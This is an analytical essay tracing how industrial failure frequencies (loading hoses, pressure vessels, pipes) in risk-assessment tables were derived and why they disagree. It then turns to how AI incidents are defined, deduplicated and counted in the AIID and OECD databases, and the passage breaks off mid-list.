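Loading hoses carry liquids between storage tanks and tankers. A guideline for liquefied natural gas from the consultancy DNV gave 4 × 10⁻⁶ hose ruptures and 4 × 10⁻⁵ leaks per hour of use. DNV's *Searching for the source of a hose leak frequency* (2015) is an account by one of its analysts, who wanted to know where these figures came from.

The analyst traced the citations back through the Bevi manual, the Purple Book and the COVO study to two older works. One was Welker's 1976 analysis of liquefied gas transfer to and from ships, which cited a 1972 reliability textbook by Green and Bourne of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. The other was a 1971 article by Jacobs.

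| Source | Hose failures per hour | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bevi manual (2009) | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | Purple Book |
| Purple Book (1999) | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | COVO's value for lightly stressed hoses |
| COVO study (1981) | 4 × 10⁻⁶ (light stress), 4 × 10⁻⁵ (heavy stress) | Welker and Jacobs |
| Welker (1976) | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Green and Bourne, another paper, and engineering judgement |
| Green and Bourne (1972) | 4 × 10⁻⁶ (light stress), 4 × 10⁻⁵ (heavy stress) | Past experience |
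| Jacobs (1971) | 4.12 × 10⁻⁶ | None |

None of these sources gives the number of hoses or the number of failures. Green and Bourne list hoses among hydraulic and pneumatic components but do not say where the values came from. The other paper Welker cited has no hose data and instead estimates serious incidents at storage tanks around Rotterdam. Jacobs's figure, for "hoses & joints", appears in an example reliability analysis of a domestic washing machine. The analyst concluded that the rupture frequency came either from washing machines or from an unknown source in the nuclear industry.

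The meaning of the number also changed as later sources reused it. Green and Bourne did not specify that their hose failures were ruptures, and they attributed a fifth of failures in this class of components to blockages. The COVO study listed the values as ruptures. The Purple Book then multiplied the rupture frequency by ten to get a frequency for leaks, and used both figures for road tankers and rail wagons. It had a separate source for ships, but the Bevi manual extended the hose figures to them.

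The figure may still be roughly right. Welker mentioned a US Coast Guard report in which cargo transfers caused spills of more than 1,000 gallons, mainly through hose failures, at 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is only twice the rupture frequency in the Purple Book. But the DNV analyst could not identify the report, so this check cannot be traced to its source either.

These frequencies can influence what a company buys. For a hose used 1,000 hours a year, the Purple Book implies a rupture about once in 250 years. For a rigid loading arm used for the same time, it implies one in about 33,000 years, based on a frequency that also comes from the COVO study. Arms probably break less often than hoses, but nobody can trace the 130-fold difference to a count of failures, and a site that buys an arm still gets credit for it in its risk assessment.

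Checking the figure against other handbooks would not have exposed the problem, because Green and Bourne's table also appears in the widely used textbook *Lees' Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*. The book's appendix on failure data has a caution that several references often quote the same data, which makes agreement between them less informative than it looks. Any first table of AI failure frequencies would also have to include expert estimates, and these would be much easier to replace later if the table recorded who made each one and what it was based on.

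### Why the frequencies stayed low

Pasman suggests that strict risk criteria encouraged low frequencies, but calls this speculation. The frequency chosen can determine whether a site meets the criteria. The Dutch limit for homes near a hazardous site is an individual risk of one in a million a year. At the surveys' rate of 0.7 × 10⁻⁴ a year, a single vessel would exceed the limit at any house where a rupture had more than about a 1.4% chance of killing someone. At COVO's rate of 10⁻⁶, ruptures of one vessel could not exceed the limit even at a house beside the fence. However, the frequencies may have come first, and officials may have chosen a limit that existing plants could meet at those frequencies.

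The way the Purple Book was written could have allowed such pressure. Where scientific knowledge was lacking, representatives of industry, the permitting authorities and central government usually set standard values by consensus. Industry had an interest in low values, and so did a government that wanted both chemical plants and new housing.

Uijt de Haag and Ale also acknowledged in the 1999 preface that recent studies had reported different and mostly higher figures for a number of failure frequencies. They kept the old figures because an update would first require a thorough investigation of the original data. Caution about new figures is reasonable, but nobody had held the old ones to the same standard. According to Bellamy and colleagues, risk assessors also often justify further reductions in the frequencies by arguing that standards have improved since the 1970s. That argument may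 well be correct, but assessors rarely support it with measurements.

None of this proves that the frequencies are too low. Pasman's explanation requires people to have favoured convenient numbers, perhaps without noticing, and the records have too many gaps to confirm or rule that out. The simpler explanation is that the COVO analysts needed a number for a pilot study, made a quick adjustment for better vessels, and did not expect anyone to use the result decades later.

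### The case for fixed values

The best defence of the tables is that regulators had no better option. If the true frequency is near 10⁻⁶ per vessel per year, a country with 10,000 pressure vessels will see one burst about every 100 years, and regulators had to decide on permits without waiting for that data. Default frequencies also keep assessments comparable and stop companies from picking whichever source gives them the most favourable result.

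An error in failure frequencies does little harm when a regulator ranks sites by risk, provided that it affects all the sites equally. But Dutch planning compares each site with a fixed limit, so the same error shifts the boundary of the area where people may build houses. The frequencies therefore need to be accurate as well as consistent.

The Purple Book permits deviations from its default frequencies. An assessor may use a lower frequency for a vessel with safety features beyond the standard ones, if their effect is indisputable. The total frequency for losing the whole contents may not go below 10⁻⁷ a year, so the largest possible reduction is tenfold. The defaults assume that corrosion, fatigue from vibration, operating errors and external impacts play no part. An assessor who cannot exclude external impacts or operating errors must add 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year to the frequency of each type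 of release. This raises the frequency of an instantaneous release elevenfold, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

This flexibility is useful, but the decision to exclude operating errors is another judgement, and it affects an assessment more than most of the engineering details do. The table also contains no adjustment for how well a company manages its plant. Uijt de Haag and Ale explain that several projects had tried to develop one, but had not arrived at a consistent method. Better management seems to have caused much of the fall in offshore leaks, which suggests that this omission is serious.

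Documenting an expert judgement reduces the damage it can do. For a later set of frequencies for natural gas sites, RIVM found no relevant leaks or ruptures in the Dutch industry's data and no useful figures for above-ground gas pipes elsewhere. It used European data on long-distance transmission pipelines instead, and said so in the summary. Readers can therefore see the assumption that the two kinds of pipe fail equally often, and can question it.

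### The attempt to rebuild the rates

The preface to the 1999 edition of the Purple Book promised a detailed study of the failure frequencies and their original sources, but the 2005 edition reprinted the old values. In 2006, *The use of generic failure frequencies in QRA* examined the history of the Dutch frequencies and how to update them. According to Bellamy and colleagues, the update project that was meant to follow never took place.

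The next attempt was the joint British and Dutch project to calculate new rates from recent accidents and equipment counts. Bellamy and colleagues chose two failures that sounded simple, a break in the body of a pressure vessel and a break in the body of a pipe.

The Dutch records contained 63 investigated accidents, nearly all from 2008 to 2010. The team found six pipe failures and no vessel failures at the sites with the largest quantities of hazardous substances. A collection of 975 British incidents from 1991 to 2009 included 19 relevant pipe failures and four failures of closed storage tanks. Another 23 British accidents, serious enough for the EU's accident register, included three relevant pipe failures and no vessel failures.

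If the Dutch sites had 1,000 pressure vessels between them, two years of records would cover 2,000 vessel-years. At the steam-vessel rate of 0.7 × 10⁻⁴ per vessel-year, which is 70 times the Purple Book's value, we would expect only 0.14 failures. We therefore cannot use the absence of burst vessels in the Dutch data to tell the two rates apart.

Counting the accidents took more effort than expected. The existing categories did not reliably identify what had broken, so the analysts often had to return to the written narrative, and they suspected that some equipment recorded as pressure vessels was something else. For some British reports from 2002 to 2005, HSE had lost the link between the accident and the company, so the analysts could not always tell what class of site the accident had happened at. HSE's policy was also to keep incident records for no more than seven years unless someone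 had identified them as critical. For a failure that might happen once in a million vessel-years, this policy discards evidence that took decades of operation to collect.

The equipment counts were the larger obstacle. The British team thought that companies' safety reports could give a usable count of large pressure vessels, but the Dutch team compared such reports with other sources and found the reports' information on equipment unreliable. Neither team found much information on pipes. HSE had solved this problem offshore by sending every operator a questionnaire, but people in both countries expected the same exercise to be extremely expensive onshore, where plants vary much more.

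Bellamy and colleagues proposed a cheaper method. After each accident, the investigating inspector would ask how many similar items the site had, and the answers would build up a database over about ten years. Companies often gather this information anyway, to find out what else might fail. But the method covers only sites that have had an accident, so dividing failures by the equipment at those sites would give too high a frequency. Analysts would still need to estimate how much equipment there was at all the other sites. The team also suggested surveying a representative sample of sites, which would avoid this bias but require more help from industry.

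Some of the same people were more optimistic in a journal article, *Deriving major accident failure frequencies with a storybuilder analysis of reportable accidents* (Manuel, Kooi and colleagues, 2012), which concluded that the work had shown regular updates were possible. This is true in principle, but the project's method was incomplete because it lacked complete equipment counts.

The accident data survived, and *Presenting RIVM's Publically Available Database of Dutch Major Hazard Chemical Accidents* (Kooi, Bellamy and Manuel, 2019) describes a public collection of about 330 accidents from 2004 to 2018. The collection is meant to explain why accidents happen, and it does so in detail. For example, in a preliminary version with 322 accidents, the safeguard that failed most often at the start of an accident was the check that equipment was ready before start-up. The paper gives no equipment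 counts or failure rates.

Both countries kept their official tables, and in 2017 CEMHD5 still described its rates as an established set that had been in use for several years. Analysts who add an accident to the Dutch database can record the type of equipment, the size of the hole and the age of the installation. The paper's list of general data for each accident does not include the number of similar items that did not fail.

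## How much published frequencies differ for the same equipment

Britain and the Netherlands both kept their tables, which give different but fairly close failure frequencies for a pressure vessel. Across all published figures for catastrophic failure, however, the highest is about 3,500 times the lowest.

| Source | Type of vessel | Catastrophic failures per vessel per year |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by the oil company Shell | LPG storage | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
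| Purple Book, instantaneous release only | Pressurised storage | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Purple Book, both types of release | Pressurised storage | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| HSE, normal conditions | Chlorine storage | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| HSE, adverse site conditions | Chlorine storage | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Purple Book, if operating errors or external impacts are possible | Pressurised storage | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Old surveys, all failures | Mostly steam | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
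| Range in HSE's own sources | Various | 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Shell's figure of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ means one failure in 37 million vessel-years, while the top of HSE's range means one in about 10,500. Because experts disagree even on the power of ten, giving the frequency to two digits suggests more precision than the estimates have.

Published failure rates also differ widely for other equipment. Risktec's *Essence of the accuracy and acceptability of failure rate data* (2018) lists five for a gasket, the seal between two flanges. The highest, from the Rasmussen report on American nuclear reactors, is 2.6 × 10⁻² a year. The lowest, which HSE uses for planning advice, is 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year. A plant with 500 gaskets would have 13 failures a year at the first rate and one every 400 years at the second. Staff would notice the difference within a few months, so the two rates almost certainly describe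 different events.

### Why the figures differ

Published frequencies differ partly because sources count different events as failures. *On-site natural gas piping* (van Vliet, Gooijer and Laheij, 2011) explains that HSE's gasket rate is for losing the segment of gasket between two bolts. For a spirally wound gasket that leaks around the whole pipe, HSE uses 1 × 10⁻⁷, 50 times lower.

Different definitions of a leak can explain much of the difference between published flange frequencies. The Dutch gas industry had one relevant leak in 1,802,355 flange-years, a frequency of 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flange-year, about one-eighteenth of Bain's offshore figure for small flanges. But the Dutch count leaves out pinholes, while Bain's includes holes as small as 1 mm. Counting only holes of at least 10 mm removes most of the difference. Bain's curve then gives 1.22 × 10⁻⁶, about twice the Dutch figure and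 well below the Dutch upper 95% limit of 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. The comparison is rough because the two sets of flanges differ in size.

Analysts also leave out different causes. The Dutch defaults leave out corrosion, vibration and operating errors, and French rules go further for pipes at underground gas stores. According to van Vliet and colleagues, an operator who meets ten conditions can drop pipe rupture from the risk calculation, which amounts to a frequency of zero. One condition is that the pipe is protected against a blow from a 32-ton mechanical shovel. The operator must still include a rupture in the external emergency plan.

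Some of the differences between populations are real. O'Donnell, Phillips and Winter (2004) point out in *A New Estimate of the Likelihood of Spontaneous Catastrophic Failure* that most LPG vessels hold a commercial product essentially free of contaminants such as water and acids. LPG vessels should therefore fail less often than steam vessels, but we can't tell from this whether the failure rate for steam vessels should be 5 or 2,500 times higher.

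Rupture frequencies for pipes vary in a similar way. The frequency per metre per year is 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ in the Dutch study of gas sites and 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ in HSE's values for above-ground gas pipes. Flanders uses one formula for every industry, which gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for a 150-millimetre pipe, about 25 times higher. The two gas figures are close, but HSE's representatives told van Vliet and colleagues that theirs came from either the European pipeline data that the Dutch used or a British collection. If it came from the European data, the agreement between the two figures is little evidence that either is right.

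The last cause is the allowance experts made for modern, well-run plants, which lowered both HSE's chlorine value and the COVO value tenfold. Without it, these values would be 2 × 10⁻⁵ and about 1 × 10⁻⁵, close to the 2 × 10⁻⁵ that the old surveys gave after the nuclear screening. The allowance therefore explains most of the difference between the steam-vessel count and the official values.

### Offshore rates on land

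Applying a frequency to a population other than the one it came from can introduce a transfer error. The most common case is using North Sea leak rates on land. IOGP defended this practice in 2010, arguing that no comparable onshore data existed and that operators compensate for the harsher offshore environment through design, inspection and maintenance. DNV analysts supported the second argument by showing that specifically offshore hazards, such as salt-water corrosion and dropped objects, caused few of the leaks in HCRD.

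van Vliet and colleagues were not persuaded to use HCRD for Dutch gas pipes. It does not separate full ruptures from other large holes, and it covered less operating experience than the Dutch industry's own records. They judge a substitute population on six points, in order of priority: function, construction, maintenance, process conditions, intensity of use and causes of failure. They also acknowledge a trade-off, since a dataset that closely matches the equipment is usually small, and a large one usually matches it less well.

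Nine European gas companies collected their own data. *New International Failure Frequency Database for High Pressure Gas Installations* (Acton, Humphreys and colleagues, 2021) reports 72 incidents in about 234,000 unit-years between 2012 and 2018. The database defines a unit as a whole installation with one function, such as a metering station, because many of the companies could not have taken part if they had to count every valve and flange.

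More than half the incidents (41) happened at pressure reduction stations. The table compares that count with the number expected at the same stations based on offshore leak rates.

| Calculation | Leaks over 1 mm | Leaks over 5 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore rates, unadjusted | 672 | 182 |
| Offshore rates with an onshore reduction | 146 | 37 |

The 16-fold difference overstates any error in the offshore rates, because the companies recorded an unignited leak only if it was sudden and released at least 500 kg of gas outdoors or 10 kg indoors. At 50 bar, 500 kg of gas takes about a day to escape through a 1 mm hole, so many small leaks would never qualify. The 182 leaks over 5 mm are a fairer comparison, but they are still more than four times the recorded number.

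The adjusted figure of 37 is weaker evidence for the correction than it seems. Acton and colleagues derived the reduction by comparing offshore leak rates with HSE's planning values, which rest partly on judgement, rather than with a count of onshore leaks. They also relied on equipment counts from sample sites at two companies. For a compressor station with two units, the recorded frequency was nearly five times the adjusted offshore rate for holes over 5 mm. A correction that works for one kind of installation can therefore be unsafe for another on the same gas network.

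### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

In these comparisons, both the plants and the analysts differ. The European ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001, had seven teams assess the same ammonia store. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the store as a real site whose surroundings the organisers had disguised. It had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and facilities for ships and trucks. The teams, which included HSE, DNV and the Dutch research organisation TNO, received the same documents, could join one site visit, and shared the answers to each other's questions.

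Six of the teams calculated frequencies. After the first round, the coordinators fixed details such as pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and the teams calculated again. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest in each round.

| Event | First round | With common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
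| Ship's loading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's loading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

The teams' estimates for the 10-inch pipe differed by a factor of 20,000, although their basic failure rates per metre differed by little more than a factor of two. Their assumed lengths for the pipe ranged from 10 to 900 metres. One team assumed that it was in use for 20 hours a year, others that it was in use all year, and the team with the highest estimate had added a large allowance for external impacts. Most of the disagreement disappeared once the teams used the same assumptions. Two analysts of AI harm could disagree just as widely over the same incidents if one counted every user as exposed and the other counted only those who had asked for medical advice.

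Common assumptions hardly narrowed the range of estimates for the truck's loading arm. One team had included a truck moving during unloading, a defective flange and a badly made connection as causes of failure. No generic data existed for these, so the team guessed, and the guesses largely determined its result. Without that team, the range shrinks to 40-fold. But if trucks really do move with the arm attached, excluding the team would be a mistake, since the others may have left out an important cause.

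Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as basically one to two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's arm. Their figures support this for the pipes and fixed tanks but show a wider spread for the ship's arm and the truck's tank. The spread for the truck's tank grew between rounds because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

The teams also made different assumptions about the consequences of a failure, so they would have disagreed even with perfect failure frequencies. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that the whole contents escaped at once, others that the inner tank broke but the concrete wall held the ammonia, and one that 40% of the roof failed. For a ruptured ship's tank, estimates of how much of the ammonia would evaporate from the water ranged from 8% to 60%.

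### How the differences affect permits

Five teams produced comparable maps of individual risk. The average distance from the plant to the 10⁻⁶ contour, the Dutch limit for new installations, ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres, so the largest contour encloses about four times as much land as the smallest.

The teams disagree more about the risk at a fixed spot. If the contours were circles, a house 1,300 metres away would be inside one team's 10⁻⁵ contour, so that team would put its risk at over ten times the limit. A second team would put the risk slightly above the limit and the other three would put it below, so whether anyone could build the house would depend on which team did the assessment.

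The societal risk results differed even more. At a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, the teams' estimates of the number of people affected in one accident ranged from 20 to 2,000. The Dutch criterion allowed only ten, so every team would have rejected the site. The organisers had deliberately invented a dense population nearby. An error changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across the limit, so even a small error can matter when the risk is close to it.

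For example, suppose a site has three chlorine vessels and the rupture of any one would have a 30% chance of killing a person at a planned house. With the Dutch total of 1 × 10⁻⁶ per vessel, the individual risk is 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ a year and the house passes. With HSE's 2 × 10⁻⁶, the risk is 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ and the house fails. Nobody knows the failure frequency of a chlorine vessel to within 20%, yet a difference of that size could change the result. A frequency of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ rounds to 1 × 10⁻⁶ to one significant figure, but it would give a risk of 1.08 × 10⁻⁶, and the house would fail.

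Choices about how to present leak sizes have similar effects. In an offshore example from Risktec, one way of grouping leaks by hole size gave a potential loss of life ten times lower than two other ways did.

### The case for dropping QRA

Some engineers think quantitative risk assessment (QRA) can't be fixed. In *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, Miller (2018) describes giving up QRA after ten years of building and using the models, in favour of written arguments about hazards and their controls. The main objection is that leak databases consist mostly of small leaks from worn seals and loose bolts, whereas major accidents tend to come from overpressure, design errors or badly isolated equipment. This is a serious criticism of the offshore leak models, which predict large leaks by fitting a curve through the small ones and so assume that both have similar causes.

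Miller also objects to sorting leaks by equipment. The Piper Alpha leak came from a loosely fitted blind flange, but the flange itself had not failed. Workers had removed a valve for maintenance, and the permit system and shift handover had broken down. An assessor can learn little about permits or handovers by counting flanges.

*How I Became a Better Safety Engineer* (Miller, 2022) describes the accident that began Miller's change of mind. It happened at an onshore plant that had handled huge quantities of flammable gas and liquid for 30 years without a serious fire. A water-treatment building outside the modelled risk contours exploded after a fault in an upstream separator let liquid hydrocarbons into the water and a heater ignited the vapour. Nobody died. The QRA had concentrated on the areas with the most process equipment, and Miller regards the QRA as a root cause of the accident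 because it drew attention away from the building.

The explosion shows that a QRA can omit an important scenario, which better failure frequencies would not have fixed. The QRA may not have caused the omission, since a written argument would also have missed the hazard unless somebody had thought about hydrocarbons in the water. Miller argues more convincingly that a detailed map of risk may make people less likely to go and look for hazards.

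Miller also cites ASSURANCE as evidence that QRA results cannot be trusted to within four orders of magnitude. Four orders of magnitude was the largest disagreement over a single frequency, the one for the truck's loading arm. The risk contours differed far less, by a factor of two in distance at the 10⁻⁶ level and about ten at 10⁻⁵.

### When comparisons survive the errors

Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, accept that independent analysts' results can differ by orders of magnitude. They would still use quantitative risk assessment, with ranges instead of single values, where an accident could be catastrophic and reducing the risk is expensive. They say that stating the uncertainty is essential but still uncommon. They blame the shortage of good failure data partly on companies' fear of publicity and legal consequences, which better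 statistics won't remove.

Another defence is that engineers mostly use QRA to compare options, and an error shared by all the options cancels out, as it does when a regulator ranks sites. This is true in some cases. If a company is choosing between two positions for the same tank, an error in the tank's failure frequency doesn't change which position is ranked safer.

The ASSURANCE results partly support this defence. With common assumptions, all six teams that calculated frequencies ranked the ship's loading arm first, even though their estimates for it differed 615-fold. Four ranked the truck's tank last, and the other two the refrigerated tank. The teams agreed much less about the middle of the list, where one ranked the rupture of a pressurised tank second of eleven events and another ranked it ninth. The seventh team, which counted safety barriers instead, had placed the truck's tank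 among the most likely events. A ranking can therefore identify an event that is far more frequent than the rest, but it is a poor guide to which of two mid-ranked risks to fix first.

Comparisons also fail when the options depend on different data. Miller gives the example of two risks, 5 ± 1 and 4 ± 1, whose difference could be anything from −1 to 3. That range is the worst case. Independent errors partly cancel, so the uncertainty in the difference would typically be about 40% larger than in each risk, instead of twice as large. Even then, it is unclear which risk is larger. Choosing between a loading hose and a loading arm has this problem, because each has its own poorly documented failure frequency.

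A shared error does not cancel out when a company compares the benefit of a safety measure with its cost. If every frequency is ten times too high, the options stay in the same order, but the calculated benefit of each measure is ten times too high, so the company may buy one that is not worth its cost.

Some comparisons go wrong because the model leaves out a benefit. According to Miller, companies have built installations with welded joints instead of flanges because fewer flanges meant a lower calculated risk. Flanges leak, but they also let workers isolate, inspect and repair safety-critical equipment, a benefit that leak frequencies don't measure.

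## What counts as one AI incident

Engineers sometimes disagree about what counts as a rupture, but a leak happens at one joint, on one date, through a hole they can usually measure. An AI incident often has no such boundaries. Suppose a chatbot tells 5,000 people the same wrong dose of a medicine, and 40 of them take it and fall ill. An analyst could count one incident (one faulty model), 40 (one for each person harmed) or 5,000 (one for each wrong answer). Each choice is reasonable, but the resulting frequencies would measure different things.

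Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, still list as an open question whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Even the term "incident" was hard to choose, because "accident" and "failure" leave out intended harms and "hazard" does not describe an event, according to the AI Incident Database's *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a set of workshop slides.

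### The two main definitions

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts an event as an incident if it allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment, and an AI system is implicated in it. To decide whether a system is implicated, the database's editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the only or main cause.

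A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the injury. If a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, that is an incident, but if the robot detects the fault and stops itself, it usually isn't. AIID has a separate category, the "issue", for dangers that have not yet led to any event.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* instead divides events into incidents and hazards. An incident is an event in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. This can be harm to health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The table applies both sets of definitions to four cases.

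| Case | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless car hits a cyclist | Incident | Incident |
| A worker stops a robot just before it hits someone | Incident | Hazard |
| The robot detects its own fault and stops | Usually not an incident | Hazard, if harm was plausible |
| Researchers show that a model is open to an attack nobody has tried | Issue | Hazard |

AIM's hazards include both close calls and theoretical weaknesses, whereas AIID counts close calls as incidents. Adding or removing AIM's hazards is therefore not enough to make the two totals comparable.

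Harm is also hard to distinguish from a near miss in practice. In an early round of coding on the AI Incident Database site, 41 incidents had caused harm, 15 were near misses, and another 44 were unclear.

AIID's rules also change. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* contrasts aviation's clear definitions of accidents and incidents with AIID's own "adaptive criteria" and growing set of rules. The latest version of the rules, from October 2026, advises against reworking old entries except in planned projects. Changes in the reporting criteria caused similar trouble in HCRD, but Bain could apply the current thresholds to old leaks because the records included hole sizes and quantities. AIID's entries contain no equivalent measurements.

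### From news reports to entries

AIID's editors attach each article they receive to an incident. A later article, lawsuit or regulator's investigation about the same incident normally goes under the existing entry. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions to AIID and 1,460 incidents in it, or about four submissions per incident.

Entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) vary widely in how much they cover. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. AIID has one entry for the whole scandal, though each family's case could have been a separate incident. The scandal's start date is also unclear, because nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm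 came into use. Another entry covers an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes.

Some events can appear twice. Atherton and McGregor allow editors to create one entry for a disinformation campaign and another for a notable event within it. This helps people find the event, but anyone adding up entries will count it twice.

AIM groups and classifies news reports mostly automatically. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, first from a summary and then from the individual articles. If the articles about an event fall into different categories, the event is assigned to the category of the majority. An event with three articles is therefore classified as a hazard if two of them read like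 reports of a hazard, so its category can depend on how journalists described it.

AIM collects articles about an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. A death in March, the lawsuit over it in June and the settlement the following January could therefore become three entries. AIM compares each new event with the ten most similar ones it already holds, which should catch some duplicates, but Mengesha and colleagues still found many more duplicates in AIM than in AIID.

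Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tried to clean up these records by pooling AIID, AIM and a third public collection, AIAAIC. They counted each event or continuing episode, along with any later lawsuits, as one incident and arrived at 9,001 incidents since 2016, 6,129 of them from AIM alone. They used a language model to group the records and told it to keep two records separate when unsure, because a wrong merger would erase an incident, whereas a missed one would leave a duplicate. That rule is sensible for an archive, but the remaining duplicates make the count too high.

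### One search in two databases

Mengesha and colleagues searched both AIID and AIM for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. The table shows how much the result depends on what one counts.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Instances those entries stand for | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | About 5,000 to 55,000 times |
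| AIID entries about one individual | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| AIM entries | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times |
| Individual cases in AIM after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

Nearly all the instances in AIID come from two of the 2025 entries. One concerns a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other concerns an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms. OpenAI's statement was about users at risk, who did not necessarily get a bad reply, so part of the total looks more like exposure than harm. A language model also only roughly estimated the number of instances for each entry, by default from little more than the title and a short description.

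In AIM, most of the matches were duplicates or general articles about the problem. Removing these left four cases from 85 entries.

Individual cases tripled in both databases, but this is weak evidence of a trend because the counts are tiny and the two databases probably draw on many of the same news stories. The OECD also changed AIM's method in November 2024, replacing older machine-learning techniques with language models, and is still reprocessing the earlier entries, so some of the rise from 8 matches to 77 may come from the new method.

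Other searches have the same problem. For wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match, AIID had six matching entries in both 2022 and 2024, but the estimated number of arrests rose from six to between 15 and 71. For investment scams using deepfakes, the 21 entries for 2025 represented an estimated 23 to 970,166 victims. The upper estimate is about 42,000 times the lower one, a wider range than the seven teams in the ASSURANCE project produced for any failure at the ammonia plant.

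Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to file a study as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifying particular cases. If editors applied this rule to the two large entries on self-harm, AIID's total for 2025 would probably fall to a few dozen at most, even though the chatbots would be no safer.

### Causes, allegations and severity

An event enters AIID only if AI helped to cause it, so the editors must form a view on the cause before they can count it. By contrast, an oil platform's operator can report a leak without knowing the cause, and the leak counts whether a worn seal or a careless fitter was responsible.

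That view is often a guess. Paeth and colleagues point out that the editors have to judge what would have happened without the AI system, and that this may be impossible to know. When someone dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, even the complete transcript may not show whether the person would otherwise have lived. Mandatory reporting would help with missing technical details, but it would not remove this uncertainty.

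AIID also records allegations without judging whether they are true. Allmendinger and colleagues likewise counted a harm as reported if someone had alleged it in a lawsuit. Including allegations is reasonable because courts take years and many cases settle without a finding. But the resulting count mixes proven harms with disputed ones, and a past year's total can fall if later reporting shows that a supposed deepfake was authentic.

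Incidents vary in severity as much as in size. Atherton and McGregor count deaths as incidents, but also a corrected court filing, an unjustified account suspension or a narrowly avoided collision. An average over such a mixture gives little information about any of them. Offshore records also mix small leaks with large ones, but analysts can separate them by hole size.

The standard fields of an AIID entry do not include severity. A separate set of labels from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classifies kinds of harm and separates actual harms from near misses, but in 2024 it covered only 214 of more than 750 incidents. In AIM, a language model rates the severity of every event using up to three news articles.

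### How well classifiers agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between two people classifying the same items with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Mengesha and colleagues asked small groups of people to decide whether AIID entries matched a given question. Kappa between pairs averaged 0.56 for injuries involving driverless vehicles and 0.68 for harms involving chatbots. This is moderate to fairly good agreement, but with only twelve matching entries, a dispute over three changes the count by a quarter.

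For driverless vehicles, people agreed well on whether the specified harm had occurred (0.80) but less well on whether the entry concerned the right kind of vehicle (0.67). This may be because news reports often blur the difference between a car that drives itself and one that assists a driver.

A language model agreed with the human raters slightly more than they agreed with each other, at 0.69 and 0.81. The test had only three or four raters per question, and one of them agreed perfectly with the model on chatbots, possibly because the model's answers had leaked. The test is therefore decent evidence that a model can do this job about as well as a person, but not that it does it better.

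Allmendinger and colleagues got higher agreement. Their main coder, a language model, reached a kappa of 0.92 with a human on 100 incidents. A second model agreed with it at 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk, but at only 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed the system. Much of the improvement probably comes from their detailed codebook, which has rules for close calls. For example, false content is misinformation if it was just wrong, and misuse if somebody deliberately used it to do harm. However, the coders labelled incidents that had already passed a screening, which is easier than deciding whether something is an incident. The two models also came from the same company, so they may make the same mistakes.

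Incident counts depend on the source material as well as the classifier. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) used three language models to sort 6,639 records: 6,297 technical security advisories and 342 news-style summaries from AIAAIC. The paper treats its counts of the AIAAIC harms as less reliable because they rest on weaker measurement.

### Asking a more precise question

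Mengesha and colleagues propose that analysts stop counting "AI incidents" in general and start from a question with four parts:

Among S that O, how many R per T?

S is the subject at risk, O is the opportunity for harm, R is the event to count, and T is the period. In the self-harm search, S was conversations between US users and chatbots, O was a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, R was the chatbot encouraging or failing to discourage them, and T was a calendar year.

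Changing one part can change the answer completely:

- **S:** If the subject is teenagers, every case involving an adult drops out.
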